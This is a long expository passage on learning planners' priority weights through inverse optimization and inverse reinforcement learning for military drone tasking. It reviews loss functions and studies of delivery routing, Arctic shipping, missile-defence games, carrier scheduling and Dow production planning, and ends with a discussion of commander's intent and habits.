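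Slack also fixes the all-zero weights that exact methods give for plans with room to spare, such as 5 flight hours in the north and 3 in the south. If the weights must add up to 1, the smallest possible shortfall is 1 point, and it occurs whenever the northern weight is at least as large as the southern one. In *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit*, Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2019) proved that adding an error term always restores a solution in such cases. They also devised a score from 0 to 1 for how well the weights fit, similar to R² in regression.

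### Measuring how badly the weights fit

The slack in the last example measures misfit in points of score. This is the suboptimality loss, which Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduced:

suboptimality loss = score of the best plan − score of the observed plan, both under the weights being tried.

An older alternative compares the decisions themselves:

distance loss = distance from the observed plan to the nearest plan that is best under the weights being tried.

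The suboptimality loss and the distance loss can differ sharply. If two drones swap tasks and the only effect is a slightly longer flight for one of them, the suboptimality loss is tiny, but the distance loss counts every changed assignment. If a planner instead moves one drone onto a route past a missile battery, the distance loss is small, but the suboptimality loss may be large.

Minimizing distance has stronger statistical guarantees. Chan and colleagues report a proof by Aswani and colleagues that, as the data grow, this method fits the observed decisions as closely as the model allows. Under stricter conditions, it also recovers the true weights. But these results require a strictly curved objective, which a plain weighted sum is not, and minimizing distance is NP-hard in general.

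Distance can also jump when the weights barely change. For the planner who flew 5 hours north and 3 south, the distance loss is smallest when the southern weight is zero. Every plan with 6 northern hours is then optimal, and the nearest, 6 north and 3 south, is one hour away. With even a tiny positive weight on the south, the only optimal plan is 6 north and 4 south, which is 1.41 hours away. Minimizing the distance loss therefore gives southern hours no value, even though the planner flew three of them.

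Suboptimality is easier to compute because the loss is convex in the weights, but low suboptimality doesn't guarantee similar plans. Minimizing it can also produce poor weights. In *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, Li, Wu and Mao (2025) simulated a problem in which this pushed all the weights towards zero. The sizes of the weights were meaningless, but their signs happened to be right, which was enough to predict every decision correctly.

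Li and colleagues' own method subtracts a small penalty, based on the size of the decision variables, from each score so that the best decision changes smoothly with the weights. In another simulation with 1,000 noisy decisions, the error in the weights was 0.38 with this method and 4.56 with the suboptimality loss. The errors in the decisions were much closer, at 1.33 and 1.60. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a commander can read the learned weights as the planner's priorities.

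Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues deal with the collapse to zero differently. Their augmented suboptimality loss adds slack to the margin rule behind the incenter:

augmented loss = largest value of (score of x + distance from x to the observed plan) − score of the observed plan.

With all weights at zero, this loss equals the distance to the most different plan, so zero weights no longer look like a perfect fit.

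The right loss also depends on the source of the noise. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* pairs the distance loss with errors in the recorded decision, such as a log that shows 5.9 flight hours instead of 6. It pairs the suboptimality loss with random changes in the weights, as when a planner values a drone at 1.4 points one day and 3.1 the next. A recording error could explain plan D, since a clerk could enter D by mistake when the planner chose B, but no random change in L could lead a planner to choose D.

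If the file of past plans is small, the weights may also fit the noise in it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues guard against this by choosing weights that do well even on the least favourable data close to the observed data. In their simulations, this method often predicted new decisions better than earlier methods.

### A planner who chooses with some randomness

A third approach starts from a probability for each choice. In the most common model, planners usually pick good plans and make small mistakes more often than large ones:

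probability of choosing plan x = exp(β × score of x) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all allowed plans.

The number β measures how consistent the planner is. When β = 0, the planner picks at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best plan. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, on which Chen and colleagues build, uses the same formula for sequences of actions. The best weights maximize the likelihood, which is the combined probability of the observed choices.

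With β = 1, the likelihood of B, E and H is highest at an L of about 1.47. At that value, the model gives the planner a 43 per cent chance of choosing B, 52 per cent for E and 18 per cent for H. This estimate of L is close to the earlier answer of 1.5 because the negative log-likelihood, divided by β, is a smoothed version of the total suboptimality, and the two converge as β grows.

The chance of making all three choices is about 4 per cent. A planner who picked at random would make them just over 6 per cent of the time (one chance in four in mission 1 and one in two in each of the others). Fixing β at 1 therefore hides how weak the evidence is. If the software estimates β from the same choices, the estimate will describe a planner who chooses almost at random, and the choices will provide almost no information about L.

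The formula can also be slow to compute, because it sums over all allowed plans, while the suboptimality loss needs only the best one. Ten tasks can be assigned to ten drones, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. Near-duplicate plans also distort the probabilities. If the solver listed plan G twice, with different take-off orders, the predicted chance of H would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent, although the planner's real choice would be the same.

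Most importantly, the model treats every departure from the best plan as chance. If the planner chose H because of a missile battery, treating H as a random choice with an 18 per cent probability hides that reason, and knowing it would have changed the next plan.

### Telling planners and situations apart

If the plans conflict because different people made them, the obvious remedy is to learn separate weights for each person. When the plans don't record who made them, software can look for groups of similar choices. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Nikolaidis and colleagues, who clustered demonstrations by behaviour and inferred a reward for each cluster.

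Splitting the file leaves less evidence for each planner. If a file of 320 plans is the work of four planners with 80 plans each, the limit that Fatemi and colleagues proved for the error rate with five weights rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Grouping can also overfit, since with one group per plan, every supported plan fits perfectly. A fair test is whether the groups predict plans that the software did not use to form them.

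Weaker planners' choices can still be useful if it is known how weak the planners are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that several demonstrators of known skill can greatly reduce the set of compatible rewards. Suppose an expert chooses B in mission 1, and a trainee, whose plans are always within one point of the best, chooses C. The expert's choice puts L between 1.2 and 2. C is within one point of B only if L is at least 1.33, so the trainee's choice narrows the range to between 1.33 and 2.

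When the same planner faces different circumstances, the weights can depend on those circumstances. Suppose the team had ten drones in missions 1 and 2 but only four in mission 3, and the planner cares about the share of the fleet lost. The score is then coverage minus K times expected losses divided by fleet size. Choosing B and E requires K to be between 12 and 15, and choosing H requires K to be at least 12, so a single K anywhere from 12 to 15 explains all three choices.

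This explanation also implies that, with a fleet of five, a drone should be worth between 2.4 and 3 points. This prediction needs testing because anything else that set mission 3 apart, even the day of the week, could separate H from the other choices equally well.

Li and colleagues used the same idea on a larger scale. They modelled the travel time on each of 93 road links in Los Angeles as a weighted sum of 12 conditions, such as wind speed and visibility, so they had to estimate 1,116 weights. With two years of data, the routes from their method had a relative regret of 0.84 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the suboptimality loss. Their method was also faster, taking 11 seconds instead of 256. However, the researchers computed the observed routes as shortest paths from real travel times instead of recording drivers' choices, so the test provides little evidence about how people's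 priorities vary.

### A shared goal and personal strategies

Completely separate weights ignore what planners have in common. Chen and colleagues instead split the reward of each group of demonstrators into two parts:

reward for strategy i = shared task reward + αᵢ × strategy reward i,

where αᵢ is the relative weight of the strategy. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, so whatever the groups share tends to end up in the task reward. The method assumes that everyone puts the task ahead of personal style, as tennis players all try to win but some rush the net and others wait for an opening.

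The researchers compared this method with AIRL, an established method that learned one reward from all the demonstrations together. In a simulation with 20 ways of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the new method's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, against 0.51 for AIRL. For a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled forward, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. The new method also recovered the individual styles of pole balancing somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.779 against 0.635 for AIRL, even though AIRL learned from each style separately in this comparison.

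These simulations favoured the method, because the researchers produced the demonstrations by training programs on a task reward plus a style reward, which is the structure the method assumes. In a test with people, ten students guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes, and after 30 minutes of training on each stroke the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. It returned 90 per cent with topspin, its best stroke. Nobody knows the students' true rewards, so this test shows only that the robot learned the strokes. In every test, the researchers gave the method the style label of each demonstration.

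The solver needs both the shared value and the planner's personal adjustment, because the shared value alone can be a poor basis for planning. Suppose one planner's L is 1.5 and another's is 3, and the software chooses the shared value that minimizes the sum of the squared differences from theirs. The shared value is then 2.25, at which the solver would choose C, F and G, contradicting every choice that either planner made.

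Benac and colleagues have since applied a similar split to single episodes, without labels. Their method learns one reward from the recorded data and keeps it fixed. For each episode, it then searches for the smallest change in the reward that would make the expert's actions nearly optimal. For the invented planner, the shared L might be 1.5, with no change in missions 1 and 2 and an increase of 1.5 in mission 3. A large change suggests that the record of that mission may be missing something.

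In a simulated navigation task, a hidden signal indicated whether the expert should turn left or right at a junction. The shared reward alone predicted 67.9 per cent of the actions there, and adding the small changes raised this to 99.6 per cent. The changes averaged 1.2 in size with one hidden signal and 2.7 with two independent ones, so their size roughly tracked the amount of missing information.

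The method gave a similar result on real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The average change was 13.7 when the software was given only the time and 5.6 when it was given all the recorded measurements. In the second case, the share of clinicians' actions that it matched rose from 63 to 89 per cent, but this does not measure how well it predicts, because the method fits each change to the same actions it explains. The method also assumes that the clinicians were nearly always right. A clinician's mistake would look exactly like missing information, so a large change is a reason to check whether information was missing but does not prove that it was.

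### Weights whose plans beat the observed ones

These methods are all meant to explain what people did, but a tasking system may be more useful if it improves on hurried plans. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPLASH!* for uncrewed boats playing capture the flag. They trained a program to imitate mediocre human players, who chose between options such as attacking and defending, and then made it play progressively worse by adding more random choices. The learned reward has to rank the less random games higher.

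Because a random move can be lucky, the researchers removed any pair of games in which the supposedly better one had a lower score or a worse result. In simulation, the learned rewards followed the state of the game much better than those of an earlier method, and they also ran a resulting strategy on real boats in Boston. Removing those pairs relied on the game's score, though, and a mission may not have a score that everyone accepts.

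Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, needs only the criteria. The aim is to find weights under which the solver's plan is at least as good as the observed plan on every criterion. The loss is

outperformance loss = score of the best plan − score of the best plan that is at least as good as the observed one on every criterion.

Suppose mission 1 also offers plan J, with 6 points of coverage and 1.6 expected losses, and a hurried planner chooses it even though B is better on both criteria. The suboptimality loss measures how far J's score falls below the best plan's. It is smallest at L = 1.2, where it equals 1.12. At that value A ties with B, so the solver may return A, which loses four drones. The outperformance loss compares the best plan with B instead of J. It is zero for every L from 1.2 to 2, and the solver returns B for any L strictly inside this range.

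Kitaoka also limits how often such weights fail in new missions. Suppose the solver's plan is the only best one and matches or beats the planner's in all N observed missions. With d weights, at most κ plans that the solver could return in any mission, and a probability of at least 1 − β (here β is the risk that the guarantee fails), the chance of failure in a new mission is at most

(2 ÷ N) × (d log₂(2eNκ² ÷ d) + log₂(2/β)).

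For five weights, four possible plans per mission and 95 per cent confidence, about 3,400 missions are enough to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. Fatemi and colleagues' bound requires roughly a tenth as many, but it assumes that the planner always chooses the best plan. The guarantee becomes even weaker when κ grows exponentially with the number of weights, as it can in problems with yes-or-no decisions.

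In tests of three optimizers on each of five problems, the new loss did better than the suboptimality loss in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Two of the problems used real reference lists from scientific papers, and the simplest optimizer did better with the new loss in 92 of 100 cases on one and 81 of 100 on the other. The new loss did worse only on a knapsack problem (choosing what to pack under a limit), with an optimizer that probably had too little time to converge.

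The same knapsack problem also produced the largest gains. Kitaoka took optimal plans and lowered each quantity by one with 20 per cent probability. With the new loss, the simplest optimizer found weights that matched or beat all 20 observed plans in 76 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the number of weights. With the suboptimality loss, the same optimizer succeeded in 0 to 16 per cent. These figures measure exactly what the new loss is designed to achieve, on the same plans used for learning. The damaged plans also suit the new loss because a better plan always existed.

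The method does not help with the conflict between B, E and H. For each of these plans, no other available plan is at least as good on both criteria, so the outperformance loss equals the suboptimality loss. For the same reason, the method cannot find weights that select plan D.

Beating the planner on every criterion is the right aim when the list of criteria is complete and the observed plans are careless versions of what the planner wanted, but not when the planner gave something up on purpose. Suppose the planner chose J because B crosses a village, and the objective has no criterion for that. The method then treats a real preference as a mistake and sends the drones over the village. Its loss is also zero, whereas the suboptimality loss would show a gap of 1.12 points that somebody might investigate. Before replacing J, the software could show the planner both plans and ask why B was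 not good enough.

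## Three tests of learned weights: prediction, performance and agreement

Learned weights may predict what planners will choose next, lead the solver to good plans, or match the priorities planners think they have. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Suppose inverse optimization gives L = 1.6 for a planner who chose plan B in mission 1. If the planner keeps choosing B in similar missions, a solver using this value will predict every choice correctly. But suppose a later review of the unit's losses finds that each drone was worth 3 points of coverage. With L = 3, B scores 2.5 and C scores 4, so the solver has been reproducing a poor choice. A solver using L = 3 would return C, the better plan, but would never predict the planner's choice. The planner may also reject the figure of 1.6, since other values fit the same choices.

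To test prediction, researchers need plans that the software did not learn from. To test performance, they need a measure of success that does not depend on the learned weights, because the solver's plan always scores best under the weights it was given. To test agreement, they have to ask the planners whether they agree with the weights.

### Predicting delivery routes

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition to predict the order in which experienced delivery drivers visit their stops. Drivers often departed from their planned routes, and the organizers wanted software that captured what the drivers knew about their areas. Contestants received 6,112 past routes from five US metropolitan areas, and the organizers tested their predictions on another 3,072 routes. A prediction identical to the driver's route scored zero, and the score rose with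 differences in the order of the stops and in the travel times between them.

In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) later tried inverse optimization on the same data. They assumed that drivers minimize the total cost of a route, where the cost of travel between two places reflects the driver's preferences as well as the distance. Amazon had blurred customers' locations to protect their privacy, so the researchers learned the costs of moving between delivery zones, each containing several stops. The zones were a good substitute because drivers usually finished one before starting another. A solver then put the zones in the order with the lowest total cost and found a route through the stops.

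A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. A version tailored to routing scored 0.0302, which would have placed second. The tailored version used a different learning algorithm and added fixed penalties for moving to a different group of zones or between zones with dissimilar codes. The researchers chose these penalties by hand after studying the drivers' routes, so some of the improvement may come from their analysis rather than the learned costs. Amazon devised the zone codes, so the patterns in them may partly reflect how Amazon plans routes.

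Small errors add little to the score. The tailored version put about 32 per cent of zones in the wrong position, counting both zones in each swapped pair. In one test route, 31.6 per cent of the zones were out of place, but the score was only 0.0117 because the misplaced zones were close together. A route with a low score therefore resembles the driver's but may not be the same plan. In vehicle tasking, a small difference could be harmless or could send a drone past a missile battery.

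The algorithm started with the straight-line distances between zones as its weights, and those it changed moved by an average of 28.6 per cent. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest reading a higher weight as a sign that drivers dislike a connection and a lower one as a sign that they prefer it. But the predictions were worse when they started with all weights equal, so the result depended partly on the starting estimate. Adding random errors of about 1 per cent to the learned weights worsened the score by only 4 per cent. This stability is useful for prediction, but it also means that slightly different weights predict the routes almost equally well.

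Good prediction did not require inverse optimization. The winning team extracted rules about the order and grouping of stops from similar past routes, then searched for a good route that followed them. The teams in second and third place multiplied travel times by constants they had tuned to reproduce the drivers' patterns. But inverse optimization needed little data here. With a fifth of the training routes, the tailored version still scored 0.0334, enough for second place.

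None of these scores measures how good a route is. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) points out that the competition left out the total cost of the route, one of the industry's main concerns. If a driver took a pointless detour, a model that copied it would score better than one that avoided it.

### Three rankings from the same voyages

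In a study of Arctic shipping, the best model depended on the test. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into hexagons about 7 km wide, treated each voyage as a series of moves between hexagons, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from those moves. The reward depended on 20 known quantities, including ice thickness, wind, the position of the destination and characteristics of the ship.

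The simplest model was a weighted sum of these quantities, with the same weights for every ship. The second was a nonlinear formula, also shared by all ships, in which the quantities could interact. For example, wind might matter more in thick ice. The third added eight hidden variables per ship, which software inferred from three of the ship's other voyages. These variables were supposed to capture preferences missing from the recorded data.

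| Reward | Typical probability given to the ship's actual next move | Complete routes | How often a newly trained program reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 17% | Within 46 km of the real route | 38.5% at its peak, later 17.5% |
| Nonlinear | 23% | 12 to 14 times too long | 59% |
| Nonlinear with hidden variables | 20% | 12 to 14 times too long | 59% |

The probabilities are geometric means for 41 ships that were not used to fit the models, and random guessing would give 15 per cent. The nonlinear formula predicted single moves best and beat the weighted sum on 36 of the 41 ships. When the researchers used the rewards to generate complete routes, however, the weighted sum produced the most realistic ones. Its routes followed the right corridor, but none of the six that the researchers plotted reached the destination.

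The last column is closest to how a tasking system would use learned weights. The researchers kept each reward fixed and trained a new navigation program from scratch to maximize it. With the weighted sum, the program reached the destination less often as training went on, because it learned to collect more reward by loitering in favourable waters. A reward can therefore look reasonable until strong optimization exposes its flaws. Reaching the destination is also a low standard for performance, as it doesn't show whether the route was safe or economical.

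Better prediction did not reliably lead to better results in this test. The original software for the hidden-variable method gave the actual next move a probability of about 28 per cent, the highest of any learned reward, but programs trained on its reward reached the destination only 35 per cent of the time on average, with large differences between runs. A program that imitated captains from the earlier part of each voyage, without learning a reward, predicted moves much better than any of the learned rewards, at 44 per cent.

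The researchers also asked whether the hidden variables reflected real preferences. The ships differed in behaviour, mainly in speed, and a ship's identity accounted for about a third of the variation in the researchers' measures. But ships also sail different routes through different ice. The researchers used the F-ratio to compare the variation between ships with the variation among each ship's own voyages. On a subset of routes with at least three voyages each, removing each route's average lowered the F-ratio for speed from 3.66 to 0.44, so most of the apparent difference between ships was due to their routes.

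Changing the hidden variables alone altered the reward 60 per cent as much as changing all the other inputs. But they mostly repeated information already in the model, and a linear formula based on them could explain 63 per cent of the variation in the ships' recorded characteristics. The researchers then removed those characteristics from the data, which should have given the hidden variables something useful to add. The model without hidden variables still predicted better, with a typical probability of 25 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the model with them, counting each ship equally.

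Captains may still have personal preferences. The models covered only the choice of direction, while the ships differed mostly in speed, so the comparison could have missed preferences about speed. It is still a useful check before giving each planner separate weights. If one planner seems to value drones more than another but always plans missions in more dangerous areas, the software should first compare the two on similar missions.

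### Performance in a missile-defence game

*Apprenticeship Scheduling*, by Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, tested whether software could learn to defend a ship by studying how people did it. In a computer game, players had five types of decoy to distract ten types of incoming missile. They had to choose which decoy to use, where and when, and a decoy that worked against one missile could later steer another into the ship. The game awarded 10,000 points for each missile stopped and deducted 5,000 for each hit and between 25 and 1,000 for each decoy used. It also gave a small bonus for every second a missile followed a decoy and a small penalty for every second it followed the ship.

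Thirty-five staff and contractors at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, played 311 games in 45 scenarios. Their expertise ranged from general knowledge of the problem to professional experience in missile defence. The researchers selected the 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. These scenarios accounted for 162 games by 27 players.

The software learned by comparing pairs of actions. Suppose a player could launch a flare, a drone or a floating decoy, and launched the flare. The researchers paired the flare with each of the other two and recorded how the actions differed, for example in whether they would divert a missile or draw it into the ship. Each pair gave one example labelled as preferred and a reversed example labelled as not preferred. From these examples, the software built a decision tree, a series of simple questions it used to predict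 which of two actions a player would take. In a new situation, it compared all the available actions in pairs and picked the one preferred in the most comparisons. A second decision tree determined whether to launch it or wait.

Inverse optimization would turn such comparisons into weights, but the software learned a scheduling rule instead. Its decision trees contain no figure for how many decoys are worth using to prevent a hit, so if decoys suddenly became scarce, nobody could adjust the rule by raising the weight on decoy use.

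For each of the 16 scenarios, Gombolay and colleagues trained the software on one successful game from each of the other 15. The learned rule scored 87,540 points on average, compared with 74,728 for the players, and it beat the players' average in 12 scenarios. The researchers report a 0.011 probability of such a result by chance, but their formula gives the probability of 13 or more wins. The probability of 12 or more is 0.038, which is still below their threshold of 0.05.

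The comparison favours the software, because it learned only from games in which players stopped every missile, while the players' average included their failures. The result shows that a rule learned from a few good games can outscore a typical player, but not that it can beat the best players. The researchers did not report how often the rule chose the same decoy as a player, so the result is not evidence that the rule can predict players' choices. They measured this kind of agreement in a separate test, with a computer program in place of the human expert. The method chose the right task 95 per cent of the time and correctly waited 96 per cent of the time.

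Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues combined the learned rule with a solver in a follow-up paper, *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*. They fixed in advance the objective's weights on the cost of the decoys, the time that missiles spent following them and the number of missiles diverted. The rule supplied a first plan, which let the solver discard many worse plans without examining them. The solver then found the best plan 4.6 times faster on average with 10 missiles and 9.5 times faster with 20. Because the weights were fixed, the players' games affected how quickly the solver found the best plan but not which plan counted as best.

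### Copying a risky style on a carrier deck

On an aircraft carrier, operators schedule when each aircraft refuels, launches and lands, and revise the schedule when a catapult or the landing strip breaks down. In *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations*, Michini and How wanted software to produce schedules similar to the operator's own, so that operators would trust it in an emergency. Their software learned weights, unlike the missile-defence rule.

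Its objective was a weighted sum of 24 quantities, such as the number of aircraft at each fuel level and the number that had run out of fuel in the air. Inverse reinforcement learning adjusted the weights until these quantities had roughly the same averages in the software's schedules as in the expert's. The "expert" was one of the researchers, who played a simplified computer version of the task ten times in each of two styles. In the safe style, he refuelled aircraft fully before launch and landed those with the least fuel first. In the risky style, he tried to save time by launching aircraft before they had refuelled and landing them as they arrived.

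The researchers then ran the software 100 times with each set of learned weights and compared mission time, fuel, crashes and how often a priority aircraft landed first. With four aircraft, the software resembled the style it had learned from on all four measures. The risky style was slightly faster, and crashes were rare in both styles when the landing strip seldom failed.

When the strip failed three times as often, the risky style led to many more crashes, whether the researcher played or the software used weights learned from that style. Aircraft low on fuel ran out while waiting in the air for the strip to be repaired. With eight aircraft, the risky style was also no longer faster. The software scheduled poorly in these conditions because it had successfully imitated the expert.

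With eight aircraft, the software matched the expert less closely. The researchers suspect this is because the larger problem required an approximate method, which may not have found the best schedule for the learned weights. They also note that the learning method does not necessarily recover the expert's true objective, even when the schedules match. The researcher who played the game knew that he was putting time ahead of safety, but the published comparison covers only behaviour, not whether the learned weights reflected that priority.

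### Modelling a commander's style

In *Capturing a Commander's decision making style*, Russell, Santos and colleagues (2017) used an online naval warfare game to model how individual commanders make decisions. Their model represents a decision as a series of mental states and actions, and they used inverse reinforcement learning to compute a reward for each action. They wanted to recommend actions that a particular commander might have taken, and they built scenarios to compare rational, intuitive and spontaneous styles.

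In *Analysis of Computational Models to Describe Individual Decision-Making Process*, Kim, Veenhuis and colleagues (2019) tested the approach on the same game and on data from people supervising drones in a simulation. They examined whether the models differed between people, showed particular styles and captured different situations, and concluded that the models could capture individual characteristics. In another study of the drone supervisors, described in an SPIE abstract, researchers classified people as experts or novices by self-assessment and highest score. The rewards inferred for experts were more alike than those for novices.

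These studies measured whether a model can tell people and situations apart. This is useful for personalized advice, but a model could distinguish two commanders by how quickly they act without having learned how either weighs losses against the mission. The rewards are also attached to actions and represent progress towards a goal, so a solver could not use them directly as weights for coverage and losses.

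### Asking a planner at Dow

Dixit and colleagues ran the prediction test in their study of production planning at Dow, then asked an expert planner whether the results made sense. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order, so its planners choose only how long each run lasts. They update the plan regularly, and only the first part of each plan goes into effect.

The researchers obtained 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. They used 50 to learn the weights and 20 to test them, and repeated this with five random divisions of the plans. Several people had made the plans, but the researchers treated them as the work of one planner. Their objective had seven criteria:

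- the cost of holding stock
- stock below the desired range at the start of a production run
- stock above the desired range at the start of a run
- stock below the desired range at the end of a run
- stock above the desired range at the end of a run
- production cycles that were too short or too long
- gaps in production

The researchers learned the weights by minimizing the suboptimality loss. Their baseline objective included only the holding cost, the one item with a known price. It predicted far less stock than the planners kept. Adding the four stock ranges improved the predictions, and adding cycle lengths and gaps improved them further.

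With all seven criteria, holding cost received a weight of zero. The expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate holding cost when they make a plan. They keep stock within the desired ranges, which also limits the cost. The zero weight therefore reflects how planners think about stock rather than the actual cost of storage. The learning method also included a term that favours objectives with few nonzero weights, which may have helped push this weight to zero.

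The researchers turned their results into eleven hypotheses and discussed each with the expert planner:

| | Hypothesis | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planners do not directly consider holding costs | True |
| 2 | Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| 3 | Stock at the end of a run matters more than at the start | False |
| 4 | Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
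| 5 | Planners strongly want to avoid downtime | True |
| 6 | Planners carefully balance downtime against stock levels | False |
| 7 | Planners focus more on the early part of a plan | True |
| 8 | Avoiding low stock matters more early in a plan | True |
| 9 | Consistent cycle lengths matter more later in a plan | True |
| 10 | Stock at the start of a run matters more than at the end | True |
| 11 | Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

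Most of the hypotheses came from the weights, but the seventh came from the prediction errors, which grew towards the end of the plans. The planner explained that real orders are known only for the first few periods, so there is little point in perfecting the rest of a plan that will soon change.

The third hypothesis failed because the model used one set of weights for the whole plan. It penalized low stock more at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that planners watch both, but that the start matters more, if anything, because later updates to the plan can still change how a run ends. The researchers then split each plan into four blocks of 50 periods and learned separate weights for each. Low stock at the start of a run now had the larger weight, especially in the early blocks. This result became hypothesis 10. The planner's earlier explanation already supported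 it, so its confirmation adds little independent evidence.

The sixth hypothesis failed for a different reason. The weight on production gaps was similar to the weight on cycle lengths and smaller than the weights on low stock, which suggested that planners would accept some gaps to keep stock in range. The planner said that idling the plant is so rarely worthwhile that planners usually don't consider it. They don't create gaps on purpose, even when avoiding them risks high stock costs, so the weight should have been much larger.

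The past plans contained a few gaps, most of them short. If an observed plan has a gap that the solver could have avoided, its suboptimality loss rises with the weight on gaps. A weight high enough to rule out gaps would have given these plans a very large loss, so the method produced a lower one. Nobody could tell the researchers exactly why the gaps had occurred. They may have had outside causes that the model did not include, in which case the weight reflects those causes as well as the planners' priorities.

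Nine of the eleven hypotheses passed, but some were easy to agree with. A planner would almost certainly agree that avoiding downtime is important, and the criteria themselves came from an interview with a planner. The hypotheses also concerned only the order of the weights or the direction of a change, not their sizes. Someone who agrees that low stock is worse than excess stock has not confirmed that it is five times worse. The two rejections at least show that the planner was not approving everything. A stricter test would be to ask several planners separately and include false hypotheses that sound equally plausible.

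When the Dow researchers let the weights vary by product as well as by time, the predictions improved again. The planner confirmed that some products matter more than others, but the researchers never learned whether those were the products with large weights, so agreement remained unknown. They warn against assuming that a large weight means an important product. If forecasts for a product are always too low, for example, planners have to keep extra stock, and the weight on low stock may rise even if the product is not especially valuable.

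Every refinement also means estimating more weights from the same 50 plans. Seven criteria in four time blocks need 28 weights, and separate values for each product multiply the number again. With seven weights and 50 plans, the bound by Fatemi and colleagues guarantees only an error rate of at most 40 per cent, even for a planner who never makes mistakes, and with 28 weights it guarantees nothing. The main evidence that the more detailed models predict well is therefore their accuracy on the 20 test plans.

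Of the three tests, Dixit and colleagues omitted only performance. They compared the solver's plans with the planners' plans, but not the profits or deliveries each would have produced. A solver that copies the planners well may be easier to trust, but the company would still need to test whether its plans are better.

### How far the evidence carries for military planning

The missile-defence, carrier-deck and naval-game studies used games and simulations, not systems in service. Gombolay and colleagues suggest basing player training on their learned rule, and Michini and How were preparing to test their software in a more detailed simulator. Of these studies, only the carrier-deck one learned weights for a list of criteria and then measured the schedules those weights produced, and its demonstrations came from one researcher.

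The Dow study is the closest civilian parallel to learning weights for a tasking system. Its planners made whole plans under known constraints, and the number of criteria was similar to what a tasking system might use. It shows that a few dozen plans can be enough for reasonable predictions and a useful conversation with a planner. The researchers attribute this partly to having written out all the constraints, which left only the weights to learn. A military staff could also write out fuel and sensor limits, but an enemy can change the threat between missions.

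The delivery data are less comparable because even a fifth of Amazon's training set is more than 1,200 routes, and drivers visit the same zones repeatedly, while a military unit may have few missions that resemble one another. The Arctic study is relevant mainly as a warning that planners who face different conditions can appear to have different priorities.

None of the civilian studies can show whether software would learn an acceptable value for a lost drone. Dow's planners regularly see the effects of low stock and can correct their judgement, but an officer may rarely find out whether accepting a higher risk of losses was right. A staff could gather some of the missing evidence in exercises by testing the software's predictions on plans held back from training, running the solver's plans in a simulator with heavier threats than those in the training data, and asking officers whether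 they would defend the learned trade-off between coverage and losses.

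## Habits and intent

An officer may refuse to defend the trade-off that software has learned from the officer's own plans, possibly because some of those plans came from habit. The weights would then describe how the officer usually plans, while a tasking system is supposed to serve what the commander wants from the current operation.

### What a commander's intent contains

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, uses joint doctrine's definition of commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. Commanders write the statement themselves, in no more than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should easily remember it. If the plan stops fitting the situation, soldiers are expected to depart from the plan and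 still pursue the intent.

The manual quotes an April 1864 letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army, push as far as possible into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. He left the plan to Sherman, and in the quoted passage he didn't specify how many men Sherman should be willing to lose for these goals.

Such a statement would be hard to turn into a fixed set of weights, partly because intent changes. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the commander starts with an initial intent and refines it when choosing a course of action. Each commander also translates the intent of the commander above into terms that suit their own level. Marine Corps University likewise teaches that commanders may refine their intent after the first briefing on the problem. According to the Marine Corps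 Association's *Commander’s Intent*, the purpose lasts through an operation, while the tasks may change as the situation develops.

An end state also works differently from a weight. Suppose the commander wants to watch enough of the area that no convoy can cross it unseen, and this takes 5 points of coverage. In mission 1, the best plan is D, which reaches 5 points with the fewest expected losses, although no positive weights on coverage and losses select it. If the convoys start using more roads and the same purpose takes 6 points, the best plan is B. Software that assumes a weighted sum would treat the first choice as a mistake and the second as evidence about the worth of a drone, even though the planner had the same purpose both times.

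Weights can still approximate intent within one kind of operation. But a file may contain both a rescue, where the commander would accept heavy losses, and a month of border surveillance with no spare aircraft. Weights learned from such a file may suit neither operation.

### Habits and the devaluation test

In psychology, a habit is a learned tendency to respond to a familiar situation in a particular way, whatever the result is currently worth. The standard test for it is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in the early 1980s with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. The researchers made the food unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. They then returned the lever but supplied no food, so the rats could not learn anything new from the result of pressing. Rats with moderate training pressed less, so their pressing had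 depended on the value of the food. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats with five times as much practice kept pressing out of habit.

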